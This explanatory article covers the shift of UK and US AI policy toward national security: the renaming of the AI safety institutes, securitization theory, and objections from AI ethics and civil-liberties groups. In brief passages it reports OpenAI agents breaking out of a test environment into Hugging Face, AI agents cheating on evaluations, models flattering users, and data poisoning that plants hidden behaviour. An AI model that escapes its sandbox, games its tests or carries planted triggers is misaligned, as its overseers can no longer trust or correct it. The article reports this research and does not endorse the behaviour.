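# Objections to the security turn in AI policy from AI ethics and civil liberties

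## What was the security turn, and who objected to it?

The security turn in AI policy is the shift, from 2024 on, towards describing and governing AI risks as matters of national security. Before then, officials in Britain and the United States mostly spoke of "AI safety", a loose phrase that could cover both a chatbot that helps someone make a nerve agent and a hiring program that marks down women. Afterwards they spoke more of weapons, hackers, criminals and rival states. Both governments renamed their AI institutes, the White House ordered classified tests for new models, and frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, took on military work.

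AI ethics researchers and civil-liberties groups objected that discrimination, labour and consumer harms were dropping out of the work governments assigned to public bodies, that secrecy and surveillance were growing, and that frontier labs were becoming defence contractors. Judging these complaints takes care because other politics also changed AI policy in the same years. President Trump's second administration wanted fewer rules for the industry for commercial as well as military reasons.

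### Three traditions

AI safety researchers try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. They study misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of human control, where a system acts in ways its operators cannot correct. Their remedies are mostly technical and preventive: alignment research (work on getting a system to do what its designers intend), tests before release and, for some, international limits on development. They tend to trust expert bodies with access to the models, which can quickly lead to proposals that involve security agencies. For example, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring a company to write a "national security case" for a frontier model before releasing it. The company would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in that case. A government agency could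 investigate and order all relevant developers to change their procedures.

The AI ethics tradition starts with systems already in use. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a paper on how visions of the future shape regulation, distinguishes "critical AI scholars" from both people who fear extinction and accelerationists who think regulation is premature. The critical scholars study surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias rather than speculative futures. They generally want binding law, outside audits and legal liability, and they look to legislatures and to the regulators responsible for discrimination, consumer protection and data. They tend to distrust what companies say about their own products. Boyan Milanov, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, told Politico in September 2026 that industry self-regulation would "never be reliable enough to replace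 proper safety".

Civil-liberties advocates see the state as the main danger. They worry about police and intelligence agencies that watch people without cause or act on a computer's judgement that nobody can contest. They sue, file freedom-of-information requests and lobby for statutory limits. They usually oppose executive agencies that work in secret, with courts, legislatures and the press as their natural allies.

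The concerns of AI ethics and AI safety overlap. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face, and headlines warned of machines gone rogue. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineering contractor at OpenAI, told NBC News that the root of it was "a task with poor parameters". She told TIME that such test environments are notoriously insecure. Her complaint is about bad engineering, while AI ethics is better known for complaints about bias. The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risk that governments commissioned, also counts bias, discrimination and privacy violations among the well-established harms of AI.

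### From 2023 to late 2026

- November 2023: The UK founds its AI Safety Institute (AISI) to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, and the US government announces an institute of the same name.
- October 2024: President Biden issues NSM-25, a memorandum on AI in national security with a framework of prohibited and high-impact uses.
- February 11, 2025: Vice President JD Vance tells a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the future of AI.
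- February 14, 2025: The UK renames AISI the AI Security Institute, a change the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, explained to a select committee in UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025).
- February 2025: The Trump administration targets the US institute in its mass firings of probationary staff, Axios reports.
- June 2025: The US Commerce Department renames its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
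- June 2, 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up classified benchmarks and a voluntary pre-release review for frontier models.
- June 2026: Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 replaces NSM-25.
- August 3, 2026: The White House says it has finished its voluntary testing framework but publishes neither the document nor the metrics, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.
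- September 2026: Federal agencies face a lawsuit over the framework's undisclosed details, as Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.
- October 28, 2026: The US centre, by now called CAISSI, appears under its new name in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), about a test of chemistry risks.
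- November 8, 2026: The centre's staff are reporting to the White House, and it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

Several of the American entries have as much to do with commerce as with security. A month after the 2025 renaming, Carvao (2025) interpreted it as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. He saw it as part of a race for markets. In Washington, the commercial and security arguments often appeared together, since officials could present a commercial lead over China as a matter of national survival.

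The older vocabulary had been broad. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which terms cluster together in official AI texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. In the American texts, "safety" clustered with robustness and reliability, and the best-connected terms included education, employment, finance, justice and health, the fields where AI ethics researchers look for discrimination. These texts include Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, so the result shows where US policy started better than where it went. In the Chinese texts, the term most closely linked to *anquan* was "stability". *Anquan* means both safety and security, so a government writing in Chinese could hardly have made Britain's change from "safety" to "security" by replacing one noun.

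### What securitization means

Political scientists call turning an issue into a security matter securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the full theory in *Security* (1998). They belonged to a group at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, known as the Copenhagen School, and wanted to know how something comes to count as a security problem. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out that far more people die in traffic than in terrorist attacks. Yet governments have used terrorism to justify wars and mass surveillance, while most societies accept road deaths as normal.

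In the theory, a securitizing actor, usually a person or group with authority such as a minister, declares that something faces a threat to its existence. This "referent object" is often the state, but it can also be an economy, a national identity or an animal species. An audience, such as the public, a parliament or a military elite, must then accept the claim before the actor can take extraordinary measures that normal rules would forbid or delay. Sometimes the audience does not accept it, and the declaration remains only a "securitizing move".

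Wæver had supplied the central idea three years earlier in *Securitization and Desecuritization*. He borrowed it from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that saying certain things performs an act, as saying "I do" at a wedding makes a marriage. Wæver argued that a state representative who says "security" likewise claims a special right to block a development by whatever means are necessary, and that the state and its elites define how far that right extends. He compared resisting them to playing a game in which the opponent can change the rules at any time.

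This is why the school thought securitization was usually harmful to democracy. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, trace this view to an assumption that securitization always narrows political argument. Lene Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) adds that securitization implies a right to keep information from the public, and people who lack that information cannot campaign to reverse a decision they might well have opposed. Hansen also describes security arrangements so settled that nobody has to justify them any longer, which makes them harder to undo. The school generally preferred "desecuritization", which means moving an issue back into ordinary bargaining.

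Under the theory, a danger can be real and still serve as a pretext. Some critics of the school think climate change is grave enough to deserve securitizing, because nothing else would mobilize the resources. An AI safety researcher could say the same of engineered pandemics. Other scholars have faulted the original theory for focusing on speeches, arguing that security also advances through routine work, such as when officials link two databases or open a specialist office. Their criticism matters for AI because much of the change came through contracts and reorganizations.

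Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, examined 25 American documents and statements from government, technical organizations and the press, and found two ways of talking about AI. Threat language names an adversary and is used to justify secrecy and unconstrained action, while risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm and is used to justify precautions such as safety margins. Biden's 2023 order mostly used risk language. The technical and scientific groups tended to present humanity as a whole as being in danger, so parts of the AI safety world were also making securitizing moves, on behalf of humanity rather than a nation. The article was submitted in November 2024, too early to cover most of the security turn, but it shows that both kinds of language were in use beforehand.

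Under the theory, the test for the rest of the argument is whether the security framing let officials do something that ordinary politics would not have allowed. To apply it, a reader has to identify the specific measure, then ask who could have stopped it and whether a government with the same aims would have adopted it even without the language of security.

One example is the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) recounts how the moratorium's supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose an AI arms race to China. The supporters were the actor, the national lead was what they said was in mortal danger, and the unusual measure was to stop fifty states from legislating on AI. The move failed when its audience refused the measure and Congress did not enact it.

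Dropping bias from an institute's remit is a weak example of an extraordinary measure, because ministers can change a remit at any time without an emergency. The security framing may have been their reason for changing it, but they didn't need it to act. Classified testing is a better example, and so is a supply chain risk designation. This is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and it bars the product from them. Abiri's larger subject is harder to classify. He argues that governments and companies use national-security rhetoric to remove oversight, so the "measure" is the absence of a rule. Even without that rhetoric, Trump's officials might well have removed the same rules in the name of growth.

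The test catches exceptional acts, so it would miss a slow shift of staff, money and attention from welfare systems to weapons, even if that shift did a good deal of harm.

### The three charges and who makes them

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that works on data and AI in the public interest, made the charge about remits when AISI changed its name. Its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle, said in Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of AISI's scope. He could not tell whether any plan remained for harms that ministers had earlier promised to tackle through AISI. He also mentioned jobs, inequality and the environment. Kyle answered that AISI's work would not change.

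The strongest version of this argument is about scarce capacity. Few public bodies have both the technical staff and the access needed to test a frontier model. If the government assigns the one that does to work on weapons and crime, no equally able body takes over the work on discrimination. Discrimination may then go unmeasured, and regulators have trouble acting on harms that nobody has measured.

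Objections about secrecy and surveillance come mainly from American civil-liberties organizations: the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which rates governments on human rights and democratic values in AI, shares their concerns. Their main argument predates AI. Intelligence agencies disclose less than other departments, and judges often defer to them. In 2013 the US Supreme Court threw out an ACLU challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had monitored them, as its targets were secret. As agencies test and use more AI under these conditions, more people will be unable to contest a system because they cannot find out that it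 exists.

Others have objected for different reasons. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, has criticized the 2026 testing framework, and the allegation in Hale's report is that secrecy could hide corruption and manipulation of AI models. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' response to Executive Order 14409, argues that people should not have to take the outputs of AI on "institutional faith" without evidence they can verify. Khlaaf told *Communications of the ACM* in June 2026 that training frontier models on data scraped from the web or bought from brokers also gives them capabilities that help states monitor people.

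AI Now has made the charge about defence contracting most forcefully. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) warned that putting frontier models into defence systems could weaken national security, because the models have cyber vulnerabilities and adversaries can extract sensitive data from them. She wanted independent evaluation of the kind used where failure can kill, insulated from partnerships with industry. AI Now's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that technologists have displaced the public in deciding how much risk is acceptable. In September 2026, when The Intercept published an article on AI companies' Pentagon contracts, Khlaaf called it a conflict of interest for companies to report the risks of their own products. At its strongest, the objection is that companies decide whether the products they sell are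 safe enough for the battlefield, where outsiders can rarely check and other people are harmed by mistakes.

These critics agree on less than a combined list of their objections suggests. Birtwhistle called addressing national security risks "an essential duty of any government", and his complaint was about risks outside national security. Khlaaf's statement on the same renaming did not mention bias. She welcomed the signs that AISI might look into the dangers of military AI, but feared that it would do so superficially and approve systems that were not ready. The critics' remedies can also conflict. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a government institute to examine more of AI's effects on people. Organizations that regularly sue the government have less reason to want a state body with privileged access to every frontier model, especially one whose staff report to the White House.

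## What did the UK's institute stop covering?

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched AISI on November 2, 2023, at the end of the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, AISI would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely, and would supply tools for checking training data for bias. Fifteen months later the Labour technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed AISI, and his department announced that it would not focus on bias. Kyle maintained that its work would not change.

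Both statements can be true only if AISI had already stopped working on bias or had never started. Its publications suggest that it had stopped. AISI tested models for bias in its first months, then turned to other effects on society about a year before the renaming.

### What AISI planned and what it did

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI belonged to, listed four priorities for AISI's early tests in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023): abilities that could help criminals or weapons makers, the strength of a system's safeguards, loss of control, and "societal impacts". The last included psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, effects on democracy and systemic discrimination. DSIT expected AISI to build on the work of outside groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which later objected to the renaming. DSIT wrote only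 that the tests would "likely" cover these areas, but critics had good grounds for expecting some work on discrimination.

In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, written for the 2023 summit, ministers judged that existing international and domestic processes were the best place to address bias, discrimination and mass automation. The paper set the agenda for the summit, not for AISI, but it shows ministers separating frontier risks from everyday ones more than a year before they renamed the institute.

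AISI did study bias at first. For the summit, its staff repeated a published experiment on image generators, using the same prompts on newer models and taking the first 12 pictures from each (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Image quality had improved, but the stereotypes remained. Some requests for "a poor white person" still produced people with mostly non-white faces.

The staff also designed their own test, in which a chat model played a teenager's friend and recommended a career. They invented teenagers with various hobbies, school interests and personalities, then varied the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. For a teenager who liked French and history, one model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time when the parents were affluent, but diplomat 13% and historian 74% when they were less affluent. The staff chose career advice because it could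 affect a person's later earnings, whereas many earlier tests of bias had no such practical consequence.

Those percentages come from one model and one profile, and AISI warned that its summit demonstrations were not robust evaluations. But the results show that a government team could find class bias in a general-purpose model with a fairly simple method.

In the same February 2024 paper, AISI wrote that it would build on the bias work with studies of realistic users, concentrating on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, was to lead the research on society. AISI's description of his subject covered how interacting with AI affects people and what they use it for, but not discrimination. This change of direction came under Sunak, when AISI had about two dozen researchers and had to choose what to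 test. It said it would test where it could add most value.

### Four accounts of one change

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle put it differently in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, saying that the staff were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", because they were scientists and not politicians.

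Ten days later he wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) repeated that AISI "will not" focus on these issues and added that his department was handling them through other programmes. On the same day, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) described the new name as a better match for the priorities the team had "always focussed on". He wrote that the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias.

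"Will not focus" sounds like a decision, while "doesn't centre on" sounds like a description of existing work. The written statement is closer to what AISI was doing by 2025, but it poorly describes what the government had promised in 2023. Bias had been part of AISI's work, though never its centre. Freedom of speech was not on DSIT's 2023 list, so excluding it removed nothing.

Kyle's argument in Munich has some merit. If government scientists declare a popular model biased, they take a side in a political dispute, and companies or voters who disagree may stop trusting their findings on weapons. But AISI's career test did not require anyone to decide what counts as bias. Staff changed the parents' jobs and counted the answers, and readers could judge whether the difference was unfair. AISI has since studied how chatbots affect voters, which is at least as political. If AISI stopped covering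 bias to stay out of politics, it has applied that principle inconsistently.

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, supported Kyle in the press release, saying that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". That is a fair description of its emphasis, since the first misuse risks it chose to test were chemical, biological and cyber, and its advisory board already included people from national security. It is less accurate about the institute's scope, because DSIT had written in 2023 that this covered both safety and security.

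Kyle also kept the main concern of AI safety researchers. The press release gave only examples involving weapons, hacking and crime, but in Munich he said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic", and in his letter he raised the possibility of danger from the models themselves. The institute therefore kept most of the subject matter of AI safety research when it dropped "safety" from its title, but it stopped covering a subject in AI ethics that ministers had promised to cover.

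The new remit did include some harms that people already suffer. Kyle set up a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and one of its tasks was to find ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the renaming as a broader mandate that added cyber threats, but this is weak evidence because the entry dates the change to January 2025 and AISI had been studying cyberattacks since 2023.

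Besides security, the government had reasons to drop bias because it wanted to attract AI companies and stay close to Washington. In its press release, it promised economic growth and announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. Kyle told his Munich audience that AISI's tests were not a "barrier to market access". In the same week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with harder security questions. None of the documents shows how much each reason counted.

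### Critics with different complaints

In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. Besides worrying about the harms AISI would no longer cover, he warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Kyle could not easily dismiss this argument, because he had said in Munich that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it.

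Both men also claimed public support, though neither cited a poll. Kyle said the change matched what most people would expect of such an institute. Birtwistle, in the statement that Say published, called the narrowing "out of step with what the public wants and expects".

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, was more concerned about transparency and called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He argued that if the government stopped asking what data companies train their models on, it would leave those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms, away from democratic scrutiny. His worry has a basis in the 2023 promise of tools for checking training data. AISI has studied training data since the renaming, but the studies on its blog concern other dangers. One was about how attackers could plant hidden behaviour in a model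 by poisoning its data, and another was about whether removing dangerous biology from the data makes a model safer.

Khlaaf took AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier models. She welcomed the prospect of AISI examining the risks, and warned only against superficial checks that would clear models too early. But according to Kyle's letter, the partnership was to assess "dual-use scientific capabilities", meaning scientific skills that could serve either ordinary research or a weapons programme. That is different from clearing a model for use by British forces. AISI has also said since its founding that it does not declare any system safe. None of its blog posts describes a test of a model for military use, although the government might well keep such a test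 secret.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has formed partnerships with AI companies, contrary to her wish to keep evaluators separate from industry. *Updates on AISI's work*, its blog, records voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, a wider research agreement with Google DeepMind that December and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. Arrangements like these give AISI early access to models. It depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, though the arrangements don't prove that its judgements are lenient.

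Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, disagreed with critics who thought AISI had become too narrow, and complained that it was still too preoccupied with risk. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, she called for an "AI Solutions Institute" that would help people put AI to use. She thought the rebrand achieved little, since countries such as China, France and the United States were concentrating on adoption. But she agreed with Hogarth about AISI's history, writing that its attention had "always been primarily on extreme risks". In her view, the main change was that it would no longer commit to considering bias or disinformation.

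### What AISI has published since

Bhatti was right about the commitment, but AISI still did some research on disinformation and other effects on society. The table compares its work before the renaming with the topics on its blog up to October 2026.

| Subject | Before February 14, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Image generators and career advice (February 2024) | None listed |
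| Politics and persuasion | None listed | Chatbots and voters (September 2025); how models persuade (December 2025) |
| Social and emotional effects | Whether AI should behave like people (September 2024) | Models that flatter their users (April 2026); whether AI systems admit to being AI (June 2026) |
| Work | None listed | Productivity at common workplace tasks (February 2026) |
| Crimes against individuals | None listed | AI-generated child sexual abuse images (December 2025); fraud and cybercrime (early 2026) |

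AISI's blog is an incomplete record of its research. AISI published its own bias tests there in 2024 under the title "Our approach to evaluations", so a newer post could include a similar study without mentioning bias in its title. AISI also issues technical papers, and in April 2025 it awarded 20 grants for research on the wider resilience of society. The table therefore supports only the conclusion that AISI has not presented bias as a subject of its work since the renaming.

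AISI's other work on society has grown. It labelled one blog post "Human Influence" in the year before the renaming and four in the twenty months after. Human Influence remains a minor part of its output, though, as AISI labelled at least twelve later posts "Red Team", its name for the staff who attack models' safeguards and look for misbehaviour.

In July 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) explained its approach to what it calls societal resilience, and much of its reasoning would be familiar to AI ethics researchers. *Navigating the uncharted* argues that the greatest risks of new technologies rarely come from the technology itself but from how people deploy and adopt it. AISI wrote that harms from powerful AI were already emerging and that there was no reliable data on how different sectors used it.

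AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 had a section on society. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, larger models were more persuasive, and developers could make them more so with targeted training, but the same changes tended to make models less accurate. AISI also published a finding that makes the danger look smaller, which is that AI models in real-world use might not increase belief in misinformation any more than a person's own internet searches would.

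The AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 people and found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. Researchers also followed a Reddit forum for users of CharacterAI, a companion app, and saw negative posts jump whenever the service went down. Some users described symptoms of withdrawal. People who join a forum about a companion app are probably more attached to it than most users, so the posts are weak evidence of how common emotional dependence is.

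Little of this is national security in the usual sense. Birtwistle had feared that AISI might focus "exclusively" on a far narrower set of risks. Its work has been broader than he feared, but he was right about bias. The research on persuasion and companionship examines how talking with AI affects the user, whereas the 2024 career test measured whether a model treats a poor teenager differently from a rich one.

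AISI also left two of his other subjects, jobs and the environment, out of the trends report. According to the news article *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says*, its researchers did not consider whether AI might soon put people out of work or how the computing behind advanced models affects the environment. AISI said it looked at effects closely tied to what AI systems can do, and that economic and environmental effects were more "diffuse". Two months later it published a pilot study, done alongside the government's Future of Work Unit, on how much AI raises productivity at common tasks. That study is more useful to employers than to workers who want to know whether their jobs will still exist.

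### Money, staff and choice

In early 2024 AISI could reasonably say that it was too small to study everything. That argument is weaker now that the AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

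None of these figures separates research on society from research on weapons, hacking and loss of control, so we can't tell whether the staff who study effects on people became a larger or smaller share of AISI as it grew. But with roughly four times as many technical staff, AISI could repeat the career test on each new model without giving up much other work. It has not announced any such testing, which looks like a choice about what its job is.

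Healey's package also included £10 million a year for understanding how AI will change jobs and industry, listed separately from AISI's money. Ministers therefore kept funding research on labour but treated it as separate from security.

### Who was left to deal with bias

In his letter and written statement, Kyle named two alternatives for addressing bias. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a government scheme that supports "socio-technical" solutions to bias and discrimination, meaning ones that deal with people and institutions as well as code. The other was DSIT's work on AI assurance, which he described as ensuring that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. He gave no results, budget or timetable for either, and did not say that either would get access to frontier models before their release, as AISI does.

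The government's wider answer is that regulators should deal with AI where it is used. In October 2025, a peer asked in the House of Lords whether AISI might get binding regulatory powers. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems, and that equality, data protection and competition law already applied. In describing AISI's work, Baroness Lloyd mentioned cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. She did not mention persuasion or emotional reliance, although AISI had published its study of voters a month earlier.

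Lloyd's approach makes sense for a bank that turns down loans or an employer that sifts applications, because the person harmed has somebody to complain about and a law to rely on. It suits the career test less well, because the bias lay in a general-purpose model that hundreds of apps could use, and a teenager who never gets "diplomat" as a suggestion can't know that a richer teenager did. A regulator examining a single app might find the pattern, but another regulator would have to find it again in the next app. Testing the model itself would be quicker, and AISI is the body with early access.

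Ministers have acted on some social harms themselves. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister claimed credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and for announcing a social media ban for under-16s. These measures protect people from particular products and abuses, but they would not reveal whether a model gives worse advice to poorer people.

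By November 2026 AISI had moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, and the word "safety" was back in use. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed an international agreement on AI safety called the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for the agreement. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have confidence that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is to publish details of new standards for the countries to discuss. The guardrails do not include discrimination,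 so the return to "safety" did not restore the earlier promise to address it.

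## What did US federal AI bodies stop covering, and why?

Starting in March 2025, American officials removed mentions of fairness and safety from documents that describe federal work on AI, and ordered further cuts. They wanted to rid AI of what they called ideological bias and to free companies from regulation, and seldom gave security as the reason. Security had more influence on what they kept, mainly tests for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, and studies of foreign models.

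Most of these documents come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST hosts the institute now called CAISI and runs a consortium of outside organizations that help it develop ways to measure and test AI. It also publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organizations that build or use AI. The framework is voluntary, so removing a word from it doesn't change any company's legal duties. But hundreds of organizations learn from these documents what research the government wants.

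### The consortium's agreement

In November 2023, NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which brought together more than 280 organizations. Each member signs a research agreement with NIST. Genevieve Smith, founding director of the Responsible AI Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley's AI research lab, writes in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (2025) that the first version of the agreement encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in what models produce.

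A March 2025 WIRED story, republished by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, reported that NIST had revised what it asked of members. NIST had dropped "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and now asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It no longer asked them to develop tools for labelling AI-generated content or for tracing where a picture or recording came from. One working group was to develop tests that would "expand America's global AI position".

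Concern for security does not explain these edits well. "AI safety" covered weapons and loss of control, and a government worried about foreign propaganda would want tools that expose faked recordings. The new wording is clearly modeled on the White House's *Executive Order 14179—Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Trump signed three days after he took office. In it, he called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and gave human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as the purposes of American dominance in AI. NIST's instruction to the consortium repeated the first two purposes but left out national security.

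Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a nonprofit that was working with the institute, told WIRED that the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House". WIRED could not establish whether anyone at the White House had taken part. The institute may not have needed a direct order, because the president had published the key phrase in January and Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had since targeted NIST, which had lost dozens of employees. Biderman was not surprised that the institute had to rewrite its plan "to continue to exist".

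WIRED also reported that it was unclear whether the new wording would have much effect on most researchers' work. A researcher can still study whether a model gives some people worse answers and call the work measurement. Another scientist at a partner organization, who stayed anonymous for fear of reprisals, expected algorithms that discriminate by income or other characteristics to go unchecked. The scientist did not point to any cancelled project.

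NIST has changed the list further since then. The October 2026 version of its invitation to new members omits seven kinds of expertise that NIST wanted in 2023: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red teaming, how people and AI work together, and socio-technical methods. The only addition is "security vulnerabilities". This is direct evidence of a shift towards security, though a small one. NIST kept workforce skills, economic analysis and psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits), so it did not remove everything to do with people. Dropping red teaming is also odd if security was the motive, because red teaming is a standard way to find security vulnerabilities. NIST may think that its entry on testing methods covers red teaming.

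### From safety institute to CAISI

In February 2025 the institute was facing deep cuts. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's scientists and its AI work at his confirmation hearing, and Fortune (2025) noted that the cuts would not fit well with those views. Lutnick kept the institute, and on June 3 he announced that it would become CAISI.

Lutnick gave his reasons in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He said that people had for too long used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security", and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. He was accusing his predecessors of citing security to impose rules, which the Copenhagen School would call a securitizing move. Critics of the security turn usually make the opposite complaint, that governments cite security to escape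 rules.

He gave no examples. The institute had no power to regulate, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to work with it on tests. His charge fits Biden's wider policy better, because Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests.

Yet most of the work Lutnick gave CAISI concerned security. Its staff would evaluate AI capabilities that might threaten the nation, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They would search adversaries' systems for backdoors (hidden ways to control or corrupt a system), compare American and foreign AI, and develop test methods with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The centre would also have commercial tasks. It would be the industry's main contact in government, help companies write voluntary standards and oppose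 "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Lutnick did not mention discrimination, consumers or workers.

AI ethics researchers lost less in the institute's rebranding than in the consortium's agreement, because bias had never been central to the institute. WIRED reported that under Biden it tested whether models could help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and whether they might become deceptive. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had emphasized reducing the risks of models and watermarking content so that people could tell synthetic material from real. Watermarking is the clearest loss, since Lutnick did not list it.

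Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, saw more continuity than change. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He was right that the work on weapons and hacking continued. Lutnick's list omitted deception by American models, an important subject for AI safety researchers, but the centre has since posted on its research blog about AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

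The centre's latest name comes from an order Trump gave on September 29, 2026, for agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the new term has the same legal definition as the old one. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that mentions neither safety nor security. The centre's remit did not change this time. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the six tasks that Lutnick set in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

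### Diversity, misinformation and climate change

On July 23, 2025, the White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan*, and Trump signed an order against "woke AI". Under a heading about protecting "Free Speech and American Values", the plan instructs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its risk framework. DEI covers efforts to include groups that have faced discrimination, and the administration was already attacking these efforts across the government.

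NIST had published the framework in early 2023 after years of workshops and public comments, according to Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025). Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. Officials had therefore told NIST to remove a word it did not contain, which suggests that they were making a political point rather than correcting a fault in the text.

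More than a year later, the framework had changed little. In August 2026, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) still carried a notice that a revision was in progress. A month earlier, NIST was still advising organizations to prioritize workforce diversity, equity and inclusion when they manage AI risks. The framework also lists fairness, with harmful biases managed, as a characteristic of trustworthy AI. NIST could follow the instruction literally and keep the fairness language, because the plan names DEI and not bias. So far, the framework is a weak example of a federal body dropping a subject.

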